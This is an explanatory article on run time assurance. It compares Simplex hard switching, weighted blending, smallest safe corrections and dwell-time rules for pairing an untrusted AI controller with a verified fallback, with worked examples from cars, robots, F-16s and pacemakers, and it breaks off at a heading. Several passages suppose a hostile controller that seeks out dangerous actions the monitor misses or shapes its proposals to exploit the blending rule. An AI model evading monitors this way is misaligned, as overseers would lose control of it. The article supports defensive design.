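# Blending versus hard switching between an untrusted AI and a trusted fallback

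## The problem and the ways to combine two controllers

Run time assurance means checking an unverified controller while it operates and overriding it when its actions turn dangerous. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2022), Hobbs, Mote and colleagues list road vehicles, walking robots, aircraft, spacecraft and manipulator arms among its uses. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies the same design to generative AI.

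The arrangement has three parts. The *untrusted controller* is the capable one, whose actions nobody can verify in advance. It may be a neural network, a complicated piece of software or, in some aircraft, the pilot. The *trusted fallback* is a simpler, better-understood system that can take over. The *monitor* checks whether the current state, or the untrusted controller's proposed action, is dangerous.

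Once the monitor raises an alarm, the machine can discard the untrusted action and execute the fallback's, average the two actions, or alter the untrusted action just enough to make it safe. Engineers have built systems of all three kinds.

### A small car with two drivers

*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepNNCar, a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car with a webcam, a Raspberry Pi computer and two independent ways of steering.

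The untrusted controller is a neural network with five convolutional and six fully connected layers. The team trained it on 6,000 labelled images collected by driving the car manually. It takes in a camera image and the current speed, and outputs any steering angle from −30° (full left) to 30° (full right).

The fallback is a lane follower that uses classical image processing. It blurs the picture, picks out edges and looks for a lane line on each side. If it finds both lines, it steers straight ahead. If it finds only the left line, it steers 30° to the right, and if it finds only the right line, it steers 30° to the left. If it finds neither, it classifies the car as off the track and issues a stop signal, which is this car's closest equivalent to a monitor's alarm.

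A trusted controller can still fail. The lane follower labelled 89.6% of 3,000 test images correctly. In the curved parts of the track it ran off only once in ten laps at speeds up to 0.35 metres per second, but above that speed it did worse than the network. At 0.65 metres per second it ran off ten times and the network eight. Anyone who relies on the lane follower therefore has to keep the car at low speeds.

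Fallbacks also differ in how much they can do. The lane follower can finish the lap by itself. Hobbs and colleagues call this kind of fallback reversionary, and contrast it with a recovery controller, which only gets the system out of trouble and then hands back control. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026), an example of recovery is a satellite's safe mode, which turns the solar panels towards the Sun and contacts the ground.

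### Why the better driver is the harder one to verify

Ramakrishna and colleagues give three reasons why engineers struggle to vouch for a controller like the network. Its inner workings are opaque, so tests cover only part of its behaviour. The tools for proving properties of networks work poorly on large and strongly nonlinear ones. The network also learned from data, so it performs well only when the scene resembles its training images. Its size and flexibility let it drive faster than a three-way rule, but they also make it hard to prove things about.

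Hobbs and colleagues add that verification methods have trailed new control methods by years or decades. The standard of proof is also high. Commercial aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion flight hours, and no test flight programme will log enough hours to confirm a rate that low.

With run time assurance, engineers verify the monitor and the fallback but not the untrusted controller. The verification does not get harder as the untrusted controller grows more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat it when they retrain the network.

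A fallback that drove all the time would be safe, within its limits, but of little use. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remark that "achieving only safety is trivial", since a monitor can simply reject every new command. Hsu, Hu and Fisac make the same point in *The Safety Filter* (2023), where a robot avoids all collisions by never moving, but customers may return it because it does nothing. Mehmood and colleagues therefore ask for a second property, which they call transparency, meaning that an untrusted controller that behaves well should keep control throughout.

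### The recoverable region

An accident can become unavoidable before it happens. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything but cannot stop in time. A monitor that waited for a safety violation would always act too late.

What the monitor has to protect is the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. Write C for the set of states in which no failure has occurred, and φ(t; x) for the state that the system reaches if it starts in x and the fallback then runs for a time t. The recoverable region is

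R = {x : φ(t; x) ∈ C for all t ≥ 0}.

For a car heading straight at a wall, whether a state is recoverable depends on braking distance. If the fallback brakes at a constant rate a, a car moving at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so a state at distance d from the wall is recoverable when v² ≤ 2ad. Eight metres from the wall, a fallback that brakes at 1 metre per second squared can stop a car travelling at up to 4 metres per second. With half the braking force, the limit falls to about 2.8 metres per second.

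So the region depends on the fallback as well as on the car and the wall. The weaker the fallback, the sooner it has to take over from the untrusted controller. For most real systems, engineers can't calculate the region exactly, so they estimate it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) points out that an estimate that is too large is dangerous, while one that is too small makes the system abandon the untrusted controller unnecessarily.

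Mehmood and colleagues define a matching notion for single actions. They call a command recoverable if, whatever disturbance occurs during the next step, some sequence of later commands will keep the system safe from then on.

### Five operations

Let u_U be the action the untrusted controller proposes, u_T the trusted fallback's action, and u the executed action. An action may consist of several numbers, such as a steering angle and a speed.

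*Hard switching* executes either u_U or u_T, never a combination. Run time assurance that hard switches between an unverified and a verified controller is called the Simplex architecture.

*Blending* executes a weighted average,

u = (1 − w)·u_U + w·u_T,

where the blending weight w is the share of control that the fallback receives, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The weight may be constant. In shared autonomy, where a person and a machine control the same device at the same time, *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) fixes it at 0.5. It may also vary with the danger, as in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a study on an F-16 jet in which the backup controller takes over fully at the boundary of the safe set and the desired controller flies far inside it.

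Hard switching is the special case of blending in which w can only be 0 or 1. Ramakrishna and colleagues write the Simplex architecture this way before they let the weights take values in between. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) uses the same formula but sets w from Δ, the monitor's safety score for the proposed action, with w = 0 while Δ is above zero and w = 1 otherwise. When w is strictly between 0 and 1, the machine usually executes an action that neither controller chose.

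The *smallest safe correction*, also called action projection, executes the safe action closest to the one proposed. If S(x) is the set of actions that count as safe in state x, then

u = the member of S(x) that minimises ‖u − u_U‖².

When u_U is already safe, the formula leaves it unchanged. It corrects unsafe actions using the safe set, so the fallback's action does not appear in the formula. *Physical AI* (2026) still lists a fallback among the requirements for such designs, for when the computer fails to solve the minimisation.

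In *component-wise mixing*, the untrusted controller runs some parts of the system while the fallback runs the others. In the blending formula, each component of the action gets its own weight, which is either 0 or 1.

A *random mixture* randomly picks which controller acts, with fixed probabilities. If the fallback acts with probability p, the average action over many identical moments equals a blend with w = p, but at any one moment the machine executes a single controller's action in full.

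Suppose the small car is entering a right-hand bend. The learned driver proposes 10° to the right at 0.5 metres per second, and the lane follower 30° at 0.3. Suppose also that, at either speed and anything between them, any angle from 16° to 30° keeps the car on the track. These figures are invented for the illustration. With the monitor's alarm on, the five operations execute the following:

| Operation | Setting | Steering | Speed (m/s) |
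|---|---|---|---|
| Hard switching | w = 1 | 30° | 0.3 |
| Blending | w = 0.5 | 20° | 0.4 |
| Blending | w = 0.2 | 14° | 0.46 |
| Smallest safe correction | safe angles 16° to 30° | 16° | 0.5 |
| Component-wise mixing | fallback steers, untrusted controller sets speed | 30° | 0.5 |
| Random mixture | p = 0.2 | 30° with probability 0.2, otherwise 10° | 0.3 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0.5 |

The blend with w = 0.2 misses the safe range by two degrees. The averaging formula does not include that range, so whoever sets the weight has to make sure the blend falls within it. The smallest safe correction lands exactly on the edge of the range, so its safety depends on how accurately that edge is estimated. Component-wise mixing pairs the lane follower's sharp turn with the learned driver's speed. This could matter on the real car, because Ramakrishna and colleagues found that changing speed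 affects how well the car steers and that speed and steering cannot be treated separately.

### When to intervene and what to execute

The monitor determines when to intervene, but what the system executes once it intervenes is a separate design choice. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the intervention mechanism as a separate component, alongside the monitor and the fallback, and observes that researchers have given it relatively little attention. This gap is wider for language models. According to *From Refusal to Recovery*, existing guardrails typically detect a dangerous output without specifying what should happen next.

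The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, which Hobbs and colleagues describe, separates the choice of what to execute from the choice of when to step in. It always executes the same manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5g. In a 1995 study to settle the timing, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started the recovery when they felt they had to. The results led to a design rule that the system should step in only when less than 1.5 seconds remain in which the manoeuvre would still clear the ground. Engineers could double that time without changing the manoeuvre.

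Much criticism of how two controllers are combined is actually about when the fallback intervenes. A last-moment switch will be violent partly because it is late, and an earlier threshold would leave more room. Blending makes the method and the timing harder to separate, because a weight that rises with danger determines both. In the design of Cao and colleagues, the fallback's share grows as the safety margin shrinks, so the intervention begins well before the boundary. If such a system outperforms a last-moment switch, the reason may be the averaging or the early start, and we can only determine which by comparing blending and switching with the same monitor and the same timing.

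### Error and intent

An untrusted controller can be dangerous because it makes mistakes or because it tries to cause harm. The learned driver on the small car makes mistakes, such as steering badly when it meets a bend unlike those in its training images. These mistakes are not aimed at the monitor's weak points, but they may coincide with them. For example, both drivers on that car use the same camera, so a dirty lens would mislead both. A controller that tried to cause harm could look for dangerous actions that the monitor misses, or shape its proposals to exploit the rule that combines them with the fallback's.

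Engineers treat a clumsy controller as a safety problem and a hostile one as a security problem. Hobbs and colleagues trace this distinction to differences in intent, severity and likelihood of harm. Some guarantees hold in both cases. Mehmood and colleagues prove that their system stays safe whatever the untrusted controller outputs, provided that the system starts with a safe plan and the monitor accepts only plans that are permanently safe. But intent matters a great deal to any argument that assumes the untrusted controller is right most of the time or that its errors are scattered. The best way to combine the two controllers may therefore depend on whether the untrusted one is clumsy or hostile.

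### Three positions

Advocates of hard switching argue that after an alarm the system should execute only the fallback's action, because the fallback is the only controller anyone has reason to trust. Advocates of blending argue that the fallback's share should rise gradually with the danger, so that control passes smoothly and the capable but untrusted AI keeps contributing. The argument for making the smallest safe correction is that once an action is safe, moving it further from the AI's proposal reduces performance with no benefit.

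## The case for handing over completely

Lui Sha, Danbing Seto and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could replace control software while a plant was running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality, and had shown on a pilot plant that it worked. The line manager persuaded management not to adopt it, because the technician who wrote the control code had left and the last attempt to change that code had shut the process down and cost thousands of dollars.

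The standard protection against computer failures was to run copies of a program on several machines and act on the majority's output, but this does not make upgrades safe. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old majority outvotes the new ones, and if they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues proposed running controllers that may disagree, as long as each meets the same safety requirements. They compare such controllers to an airliner's pressurised cabin and oxygen masks, which work differently but can both keep the passengers alive.

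They demonstrated the idea on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller keeps moving its base. Audience members rewrote the controller's code while it ran and could insert any bug they liked. Their changes could improve the balancing but could not make it worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing.

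Sha later called the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with two sorting programs, a slow verified one and a fast unverified one. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the list but not add, delete or change any item. It then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The output is always correct, and it arrives quickly when the fast program works.

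A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Engineers can still check whether the simple controller could recover from the state the command leads to. Sha would reject any command that might lead to instability and give every other command "the benefit of doubt". His real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary one can handle.

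### One control cycle

A digital controller acts in short steps. In each step, a Simplex system with the untrusted controller in charge does the following:

1. The untrusted controller reads the current state x and proposes an action u_U.
2. The monitor predicts x′, the state at the end of the step if the machine executes u_U.
3. The monitor checks whether x′ lies in the recoverable region R.
4. If x′ is in R, the machine executes u_U. Otherwise it executes the fallback's action u_T, and the fallback stays in charge until a separate rule returns control.

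*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways to carry out the check. If the machine behaves predictably, the monitor can simulate one step. If it does not, the monitor can compute every state the machine might reach within the step and require all of them to lie in R. The monitor can also avoid prediction by shrinking R by the greatest distance the state can move in one step, and handing over as soon as the current state leaves the smaller region.

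Suppose a car is 8 metres from a wall and moving at 3 metres per second, its fallback brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and each step lasts half a second. The untrusted controller proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. By the end of the step, the car would be 6.25 metres from the wall and moving at 4 metres per second. The fallback would then need 8 metres to stop it, so the monitor rejects the proposal and the fallback brakes. If the untrusted controller had proposed keeping the car at a constant speed, the car would have ended the step 6.5 metres from the wall with a stopping distance of 4.5 metres, and the monitor would have accepted the proposal.

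### Why safety does not depend on the untrusted controller

Suppose the car starts in a recoverable state. If the monitor accepts the untrusted action, the next state is recoverable, because the monitor checked that it would be. If the fallback acts instead, the next state is also recoverable, because R contains only states from which the fallback can keep the car safe. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

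This argument does not depend on the quality of u_U. The car avoids the wall whether the untrusted controller is brilliant, badly trained or hostile, though a hostile controller could exploit the switch in other ways, such as by provoking needless handovers. The main reason for handing over completely is that engineers do not need to estimate how often the untrusted controller is wrong, or in what way.

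The argument requires a fallback that engineers have verified in every state of R, and such a fallback is hard to build for complicated machines. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, remove this requirement by having the monitor check whole plans while the machine is running. A plan is a sequence of commands, the last of which the machine repeats indefinitely. A plan is *permanently safe* from a given state if it keeps the machine safe forever under any disturbance the model allows. A car's plan might be to pull over and stop. A group of fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop, might fly in circles that do not intersect.

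The monitor always stores one permanently safe plan. At each step, the untrusted controller proposes a command, and the fallback adds a series of recovery commands to form a candidate plan. If the monitor finds the candidate permanently safe, it replaces the stored plan with the candidate. If the candidate fails the check, or the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the old plan. The machine then executes the first command of the stored plan and removes that command from the plan.

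Under the safety theorem, a machine stays safe if it starts with a permanently safe plan and its monitor accepts only permanently safe plans. This holds no matter what the untrusted controller and the fallback produce.

Induction shows that the stored plan s_i is permanently safe from the state x_i at every step i. This is true at step 0 by assumption. Suppose it is true at step i. The monitor either keeps s_i or replaces it with a plan that has passed the check, so the stored plan is still permanently safe from x_i. The machine then executes the plan's first command and arrives at the next state. The rest of the plan must be permanently safe from there, because if it could lead to an unsafe state, so could the whole plan. The claim therefore holds at step i + 1, and so at every step.

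The theorem applies even when the fallback makes mistakes. Sheikhi and colleagues simulated seven robots crossing to the opposite side of a circle. At the eleventh step, the fallback produced a plan in which two robots' paths crossed. The monitor rejected it, and the plan stored one step earlier took all seven robots to safety. In another simulation, the fallback was a set of neural networks for preventing collisions between F-16s. When the networks flew without a monitor, two aircraft collided. With Black-Box Simplex, all 15 aircraft crossed the circle while staying 1,500 feet apart.

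A second theorem guarantees transparency, meaning that the machine executes the untrusted controller's command at every step, but its conditions are stricter. Every command from the untrusted controller must be recoverable, the fallback must find a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the monitor must accept every permanently safe plan. A weak fallback or an overcautious monitor breaks these conditions and reduces performance, but the safety theorem still holds.

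### What the proof takes for granted

The safety theorem depends on a safe starting plan, a correct checker and a correct model of the machine. The starting plan is often easy to supply. For example, the robots in the simulation begin at rest, so their starting plan is to stay at rest.

The monitor has to establish in a fraction of a second that a plan is safe forever. For the robots, it checks that every pair stays at least a minimum distance apart during the plan and that no two robots are on crossing paths at the end. The last command is zero acceleration, so the robots then travel in straight lines and never meet. Other machines need their own argument that they will stay safe after the plan ends.

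The checker also has to keep working when the untrusted software fails. Sha wants engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the software that links the two, and that the simple controller always runs on time. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) address this for neural networks by dividing one computer into two isolated virtual machines. One runs the network on a general-purpose operating system such as Linux. The other runs the monitor and the fallback and handles the sensors and motors, so an attacker who took over the network's half would not control the motors directly.

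The model is the hardest of the three to get right, though it can allow for some uncertainty. Sheikhi and colleagues included small errors in the robots' measured positions and speeds, and a laptop took about 1.5 milliseconds to compute all the states that could result. But the theorem does not cover anything outside the range the engineers chose. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a machine responds to commands, and a Simplex design for the undamaged machine may then no longer work.

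The guarantee can also fail on an undamaged machine if the model is inaccurate. Jäger and colleagues (2026) tested a Simplex controller on a wheeled robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. To trigger the fallback, they inserted faults into the untrusted controller, such as reversing its steering. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as their proof, the monitor predicted one step (0.05 seconds) ahead, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. With the same setting, the robot strayed as much as 3.3 metres in a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, and the physical robot strayed as much as 11.4 metres.

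Extending the prediction to 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, solved the problem, and the physical robot stayed within 0.69 metres of the path in every configuration. The team found this setting by trial and error, so the robot's safety depends on testing as well as on the proof.

### Why switch rather than blend

The induction works because the machine executes only actions that the monitor has checked or engineers have verified. A blend of u_U and u_T differs from both, so neither the check on u_U nor the verification of the fallback covers it. The monitor could check the blend itself, but the designer would still have to choose what to execute when the blend fails the check. If the designer chooses the fallback's action, the system is a hard switch between the blend and the fallback.

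Jäger and colleagues chose switching over blending for related reasons. The blending weight usually depends on the state, and they consider it hard to design one that makes the whole system provably safe and stable. They also warn that the two controllers' actions can cancel out or create an unintended equilibrium, where the machine settles in a state that is neither controller's target.

Blending can make a robot stall near a boundary. Suppose the untrusted controller drives the robot towards the boundary at 1 metre per second, the fallback drives it away at the same speed, and the fallback's weight, w, rises from 0 to 1 as the robot approaches. The robot's speed towards the boundary is (1 − w) − w = 1 − 2w, so the robot stops when w = 0.5, short of its goal and still close to the boundary. With hard switching, the fallback would have driven it away from the boundary.

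Their remaining objection is that a blending weight that is safe in every state may have to bring in the fallback before it is needed, which wastes the untrusted controller's performance. This is a weaker argument for switching, because a Simplex system also hands over too early if engineers underestimate the recoverable region. Jäger and colleagues drew all these objections from a review of earlier work, and their own experiments did not include a blended controller. They concede that blending produces smoother commands.

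### Abrupt handovers

A hard switch can change the command sharply from one step to the next. For the small car in the bend, the steering command would jump from 10° to 30°. This does not in itself undermine the safety argument, because the recoverable region already accounts for the fallback taking over at once. But the model has to include the time the steering takes to respond, or the estimated region will be too large.

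Some of the jolt comes from switching to a controller that has just started. Sha and colleagues noted that a new controller without information about the plant's recent state may behave erratically when it takes over. Their upgrade procedure therefore runs the new controller in the background and waits for its output to settle before switching. An alarm leaves no time to wait, but a fallback that has been running in the background will already have settled. Running it in the background does not help when the two controllers issue different commands for the same state. Passengers will then feel the handover, and the motors will wear faster if it happens often.

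### Getting control back

A fallback that takes over and never returns control is safe but may abandon the mission. Phan and colleagues say the traditional Simplex architecture works this way, and Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) make the same complaint in *Dynamic Simplex*, while noting some exceptions. For example, a self-driving car that switched to its cautious controller in a rainstorm might still be driving slowly after the rain had stopped.

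The remedy is *reverse switching*, which means returning control to the untrusted controller. Phan and colleagues offer two rules for when to do this. The monitor can simulate the untrusted controller for a number of steps and return control only if no alarm would go off, or it can wait until the state is a set distance inside the switching boundary. The choice of rule does not affect safety, because the monitor still checks every action after control returns. Phan and colleagues also retrain the neural network while the fallback is in control, penalising it for proposing unrecoverable actions, so that it is less likely to repeat the mistake that triggered the switch.

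Luo and colleagues use different methods for handing over to the fallback and for returning control to the AI, because a late handover can cause a crash, whereas a late return only wastes time. Their system decides on a handover with a quick estimate of the immediate risk and reward, and on a return by simulating many possible futures. It penalises frequent switching only when deciding on a return, since a penalty on handovers could delay a necessary one. In a driving simulator, the system had fewer collisions and performed better than the alternatives they tested.

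### Chattering and dwell time

Reverse switching can cause *chattering*, in which control alternates rapidly between the two controllers. Near the boundary, the fallback may bring the machine just inside the region, the monitor may return control, and the untrusted controller may immediately push the machine out again. Chattering wears out motors, and Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. This instability can occur even when each controller is stable by itself.

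In Black-Box Simplex, switching back and forth between controllers can stall the machine but cannot make it unsafe, because every command comes from a permanently safe plan. When Sheikhi and colleagues simulated 13 robots, the monitor repeatedly switched them all to the backup plan and back, and the robots made little progress. The team eased the problem by letting some robots follow the untrusted controller while others followed the backup, which is a form of component-wise mixing.

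Chattering can also occur without hard switching. Jäger and colleagues note that controllers that make the smallest safe correction can chatter because small movements near the edge of the safe set turn the correction on and off.

The usual cure is a minimum *dwell time*, a period for which the fallback must keep control after each handover. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, used this rule for a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path:

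u = u_U if x′ ∈ R and t ≥ t_s + T_d, and u = u_T otherwise,

where t is the current time, t_s is the time of the last handover and T_d is the dwell time. In practice, they replaced the prediction of x′ with a check of the current state against a slightly smaller region.

To set the dwell time, T_d, they simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths, nearly 1.2 million runs in all. They counted the robot as settled once it had stayed within 0.1 metres of the path for 1.5 seconds. The slowest recovery within the region where the fallback could be relied on took 12.45 seconds, so they set T_d to that value. The fallback therefore kept control for that long after every handover, however minor.

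The team then tested the system in simulation on a square track with sharp corners, using one fully trained network and another whose training they had deliberately cut short:

| Controller on the square track | Average speed (m/s) | Largest deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained network alone | 0.730 | 1.375 |
| Partly trained network alone | 0.805 | 2.753 |
| Fallback alone | 0.490 | 0.539 |
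| Simplex with fully trained network | 0.492 | 0.708 |
| Simplex with partly trained network | 0.500 | 0.936 |

Simplex kept both networks within the one-metre limit, which neither managed alone, but it removed almost all of their speed advantage. The fallback's top speed was 0.5 metres per second, so in 12.45 seconds it could cover about 6 metres. The straight sections of the track were only 7.5 or 10 metres long, so a handover at one corner could leave the fallback driving most of the way to the next. On this track, the fallback alone would have been about as fast as either Simplex system and would have stayed closer to the path.

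The result was better on a gently curving track, where the fully trained network averaged 0.544 metres per second alone and 0.543 under Simplex, because the fallback hardly ever took over. How much a long dwell time reduces speed depends on how often handovers occur.

For their 2026 design, Jäger and colleagues dropped the fixed dwell time and let the state of the robot determine when control returns. They use a function V(x) that shrinks as the robot settles onto its path, and a value c that marks the edge of a region in which they have proved that the fallback converges. Control returns when

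V(x) ≤ α·c,

with α between 0 and 1. Setting α below 1 makes the robot go some way inside the region before control returns, so that a small disturbance does not trigger another switch. Engineers call such a gap between two switching thresholds hysteresis.

A neural network was the untrusted controller in three runs on an urban test track. The fallback intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. The robot, track and fallback all differed from those in the 2025 study, so the new return rule may explain only part of the improvement.

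The 2026 design also switches between two fallbacks during a recovery. It starts with the one that can recover from more states and moves to a faster one when that is safe. This shortens recoveries but adds another handover. When the monitor predicted 10 steps ahead, each fallback alone kept the physical robot within the one-metre limit, but with both, the robot reached 1.04 metres in one test and 1.11 in another. Jäger and colleagues traced these violations to switches directly to the faster fallback.

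## The case for mixing the two outputs

Some systems handle an abrupt switch badly even when both controllers are safe. Ramakrishna and colleagues take an example from Stanley Bak's work on pacemakers. If one controller sets the heart rate at 65 beats per minute and the other at 120, a hard switch from the first to the second raises the rate by 55 beats per minute in a single step, which can make the patient dizzy.

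Blending the two outputs changes the heart rate gradually. If the fallback's weight w rises from 0 to 1 in ten equal steps, the rate climbs from 65 to 120 in steps of 5.5 beats per minute. The pacemaker is a favourable case because every rate in that range is an ordinary human heart rate. In other systems, a blend of two safe outputs can be unsafe. For example, if one controller steers a car to the left of a tree and the other steers it to the right, the average steers it into the tree.

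A hard-switching system can get part of this benefit by limiting how fast the command may change after a handover. Advocates of blending also want the response to be proportional to the danger. In the design of Ramakrishna and colleagues, the untrusted controller has almost full control while the system is clearly safe, and the fallback has full control once the system is clearly in trouble. The two share control in the zone between, where the untrusted controller has begun to drift towards an unsafe state. A small drift then brings a small correction, and a false alarm in that zone does little harm.

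### Using what both controllers know

The other main argument for blending is that each controller may be right where the other is wrong. On the small car, the lane follower was more reliable at low speeds and the neural network at high ones. Ramakrishna and colleagues concluded that the car should leave the track less often with a good blend of the two than with either alone.

Statistics supports this under certain conditions. Suppose that each controller's steering error is random, averages zero and is unrelated to the other's. If σ_U and σ_T are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the two errors, the blend's error has variance

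(1 − w)²·σ_U² + w²·σ_T²,

which is smallest when w = σ_U² / (σ_U² + σ_T²). For two equally accurate controllers, the best weight is 0.5, and the blend's typical error is 29% smaller than either's. If the fallback's errors are twice as large as the untrusted controller's, the best weight is 0.2, and the blend still beats the better controller by 11%. Hard switching cannot produce this gain, because it always executes one controller's error in full.

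The gain disappears if the errors are related, as they may be on the small car, where both drivers rely on the same camera. The calculation also fails if the untrusted controller errs on purpose, and with w = 0.2 the machine still executes 80% of a deliberate deviation.

### Policy blending in shared autonomy

Research on shared autonomy offers a method for choosing the weight. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, describe assistance to a person operating a robot as *policy blending*, in which the robot executes

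(1 − α)·U + α·P.

U is the person's input, P is the action the robot predicts the person wants, and α is the robot's share. This is the blending formula with the person as the untrusted controller and the robot's prediction as the fallback, so α corresponds to w. For example, a person might clear a dining table by moving their own arm while a robot's arm copies it. The robot's share should turn a rough reach towards a bottle into a proper grasp.

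Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, explain how the robot arrives at its action. It starts by predicting the goal. For each object G that the person might be reaching for, it calculates how much of a detour the movement so far would be:

D(G) = cost of the path so far + lowest cost of finishing at G − lowest cost of going straight to G from the start.

The robot can score a path simply by summing the squared velocities along it. It then picks the object G with the highest P(G)·exp(−D(G)), where P(G) is the probability it gave G beforehand and D(G) is the size of the detour if G is the target. Suppose a bottle and a box are equally likely beforehand, and the movement so far is a detour of 0.2 for the bottle and 1.6 for the box (invented figures). The robot then gives the bottle a probability of 80% and the box 20%.

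Next, the robot plans a path to the bottle and uses the first action on that path as P. Finally, it sets α according to its confidence in the prediction. Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee (2013), in *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces*, compared two rules for this step, using progress towards the predicted object to measure confidence. The timid rule raises α as confidence grows but caps it before the robot has full control. The aggressive rule lets the robot take over as soon as confidence passes a threshold, so it is close to a hard switch. From a trial with eight users, they estimated that the aggressive rule is faster overall only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. They recommend a low α when the robot is unsure and a higher one when the task is hard.

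This rule does not transfer directly to an untrusted AI. Policy blending leaves uncertain cases to the person because the helper may have guessed the wrong goal. In run time assurance, the controller being helped is the untrusted one. If the fallback's weight rose with the monitor's confidence that an action was dangerous, the untrusted AI would stay mostly in charge when the monitor's result was uncertain.

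### Turning confidence into a weight

A recent method reverses these roles and is closer to the case of an untrusted AI. In BlenDAgger, published in September 2026, a learned policy drives a robot arm and a person steps in to correct it. The learned policy is therefore the untrusted controller and the person is the fallback. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, calculate the policy's share, 1 − w, from three numbers:

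- S is the agreement between the two commands. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.
- C is the policy's confidence, from 0 to 1. It is high when the current situation resembles the policy's training data.
- M is how hard the person is pushing the control device, from 0 to 1.

Agreement and confidence each go through the same S-shaped curve, and the policy's target share is the product of the two results:

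f(q, M) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10·(q − M − 0.5)))

1 − w = f(S, M)·f(C, M)

The table gives the value of the curve for different levels of confidence. The same figures apply to agreement.

| Confidence | Very light push (M near 0) | M = 0.25 | M = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With a very light push, most of the change happens between a confidence of 0.25 and 0.75, so the curve works like a softened switch. A harder push moves the whole curve in the person's favour. If agreement is 0.9, confidence 0.8 and the push 0.2, the two factors are 0.88 and 0.73, which gives the policy a target share of 0.64 and the person 0.36. The robot moves the policy's share halfway to its target at each step, so if the policy had full control beforehand, its share falls to 0.82 and then to 0.73.

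This design avoids one of the problems Jäger and colleagues raised, that opposed commands can cancel out. When the person and the policy give opposite commands, S is −1 and the policy's share is almost zero. The robot blends their commands only when they broadly agree. It also calculates separate shares for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, so the policy can keep control of the height while the person corrects the horizontal position.

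Smith and colleagues compared BlenDAgger with HG-DAgger, which gives the person full control during a correction. Both methods smoothed the handover at the same rate, but the jump in the command at the start and end of a correction was 57% smaller with blending. Slowing the switch therefore does not account for all of the gain in smoothness.

The corrections were mainly meant to retrain the policy. After five rounds, the policy trained on blended corrections scooped almonds successfully in 50% of attempts, against 15% for the policy trained with full handovers. The success rates for putting a can in a cupboard were 70% and 40%. These results show that blended corrections make good training data. The team did not test whether blending prevents accidents while the robot is operating.

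Another of their tests shows that a poorly chosen weight can delay the person's control of the robot. They measured how long the robot's motion took to come within 20% of the person's command after the person stepped in. The median was 0.15 seconds with a full handover, 0.20 with BlenDAgger and 1.15 with a constant weight of 0.5. The F-16's collision-avoidance system steps in with 1.5 seconds to spare, so a 1.15-second delay would use up most of its margin.

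A constant weight can also fail when the scene changes. Maeda (2022), in *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation*, simulated a robot repeating a demonstrated path after an obstacle had moved into its way. A simulated operator pushed the robot away whenever it came too close to the obstacle. For one obstacle position, the robot avoided a collision only if the old path's weight was 0.1 or less, while for another the weight could be 0.6. A weight of 0.6 tuned for the second position would therefore have caused a collision in the first.

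Engineers can also let the system learn the weight. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) does this with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. Its system gives the person more control when the robot has several options, such as two ways round an obstacle. *Blending Controllers via Multi-Objective Bandits* (Gohari, Djeumou and colleagues, 2020) uses "blending" to mean learning when to switch between a safe controller and a high-performing one, rather than averaging their outputs.

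### The weighted Simplex study

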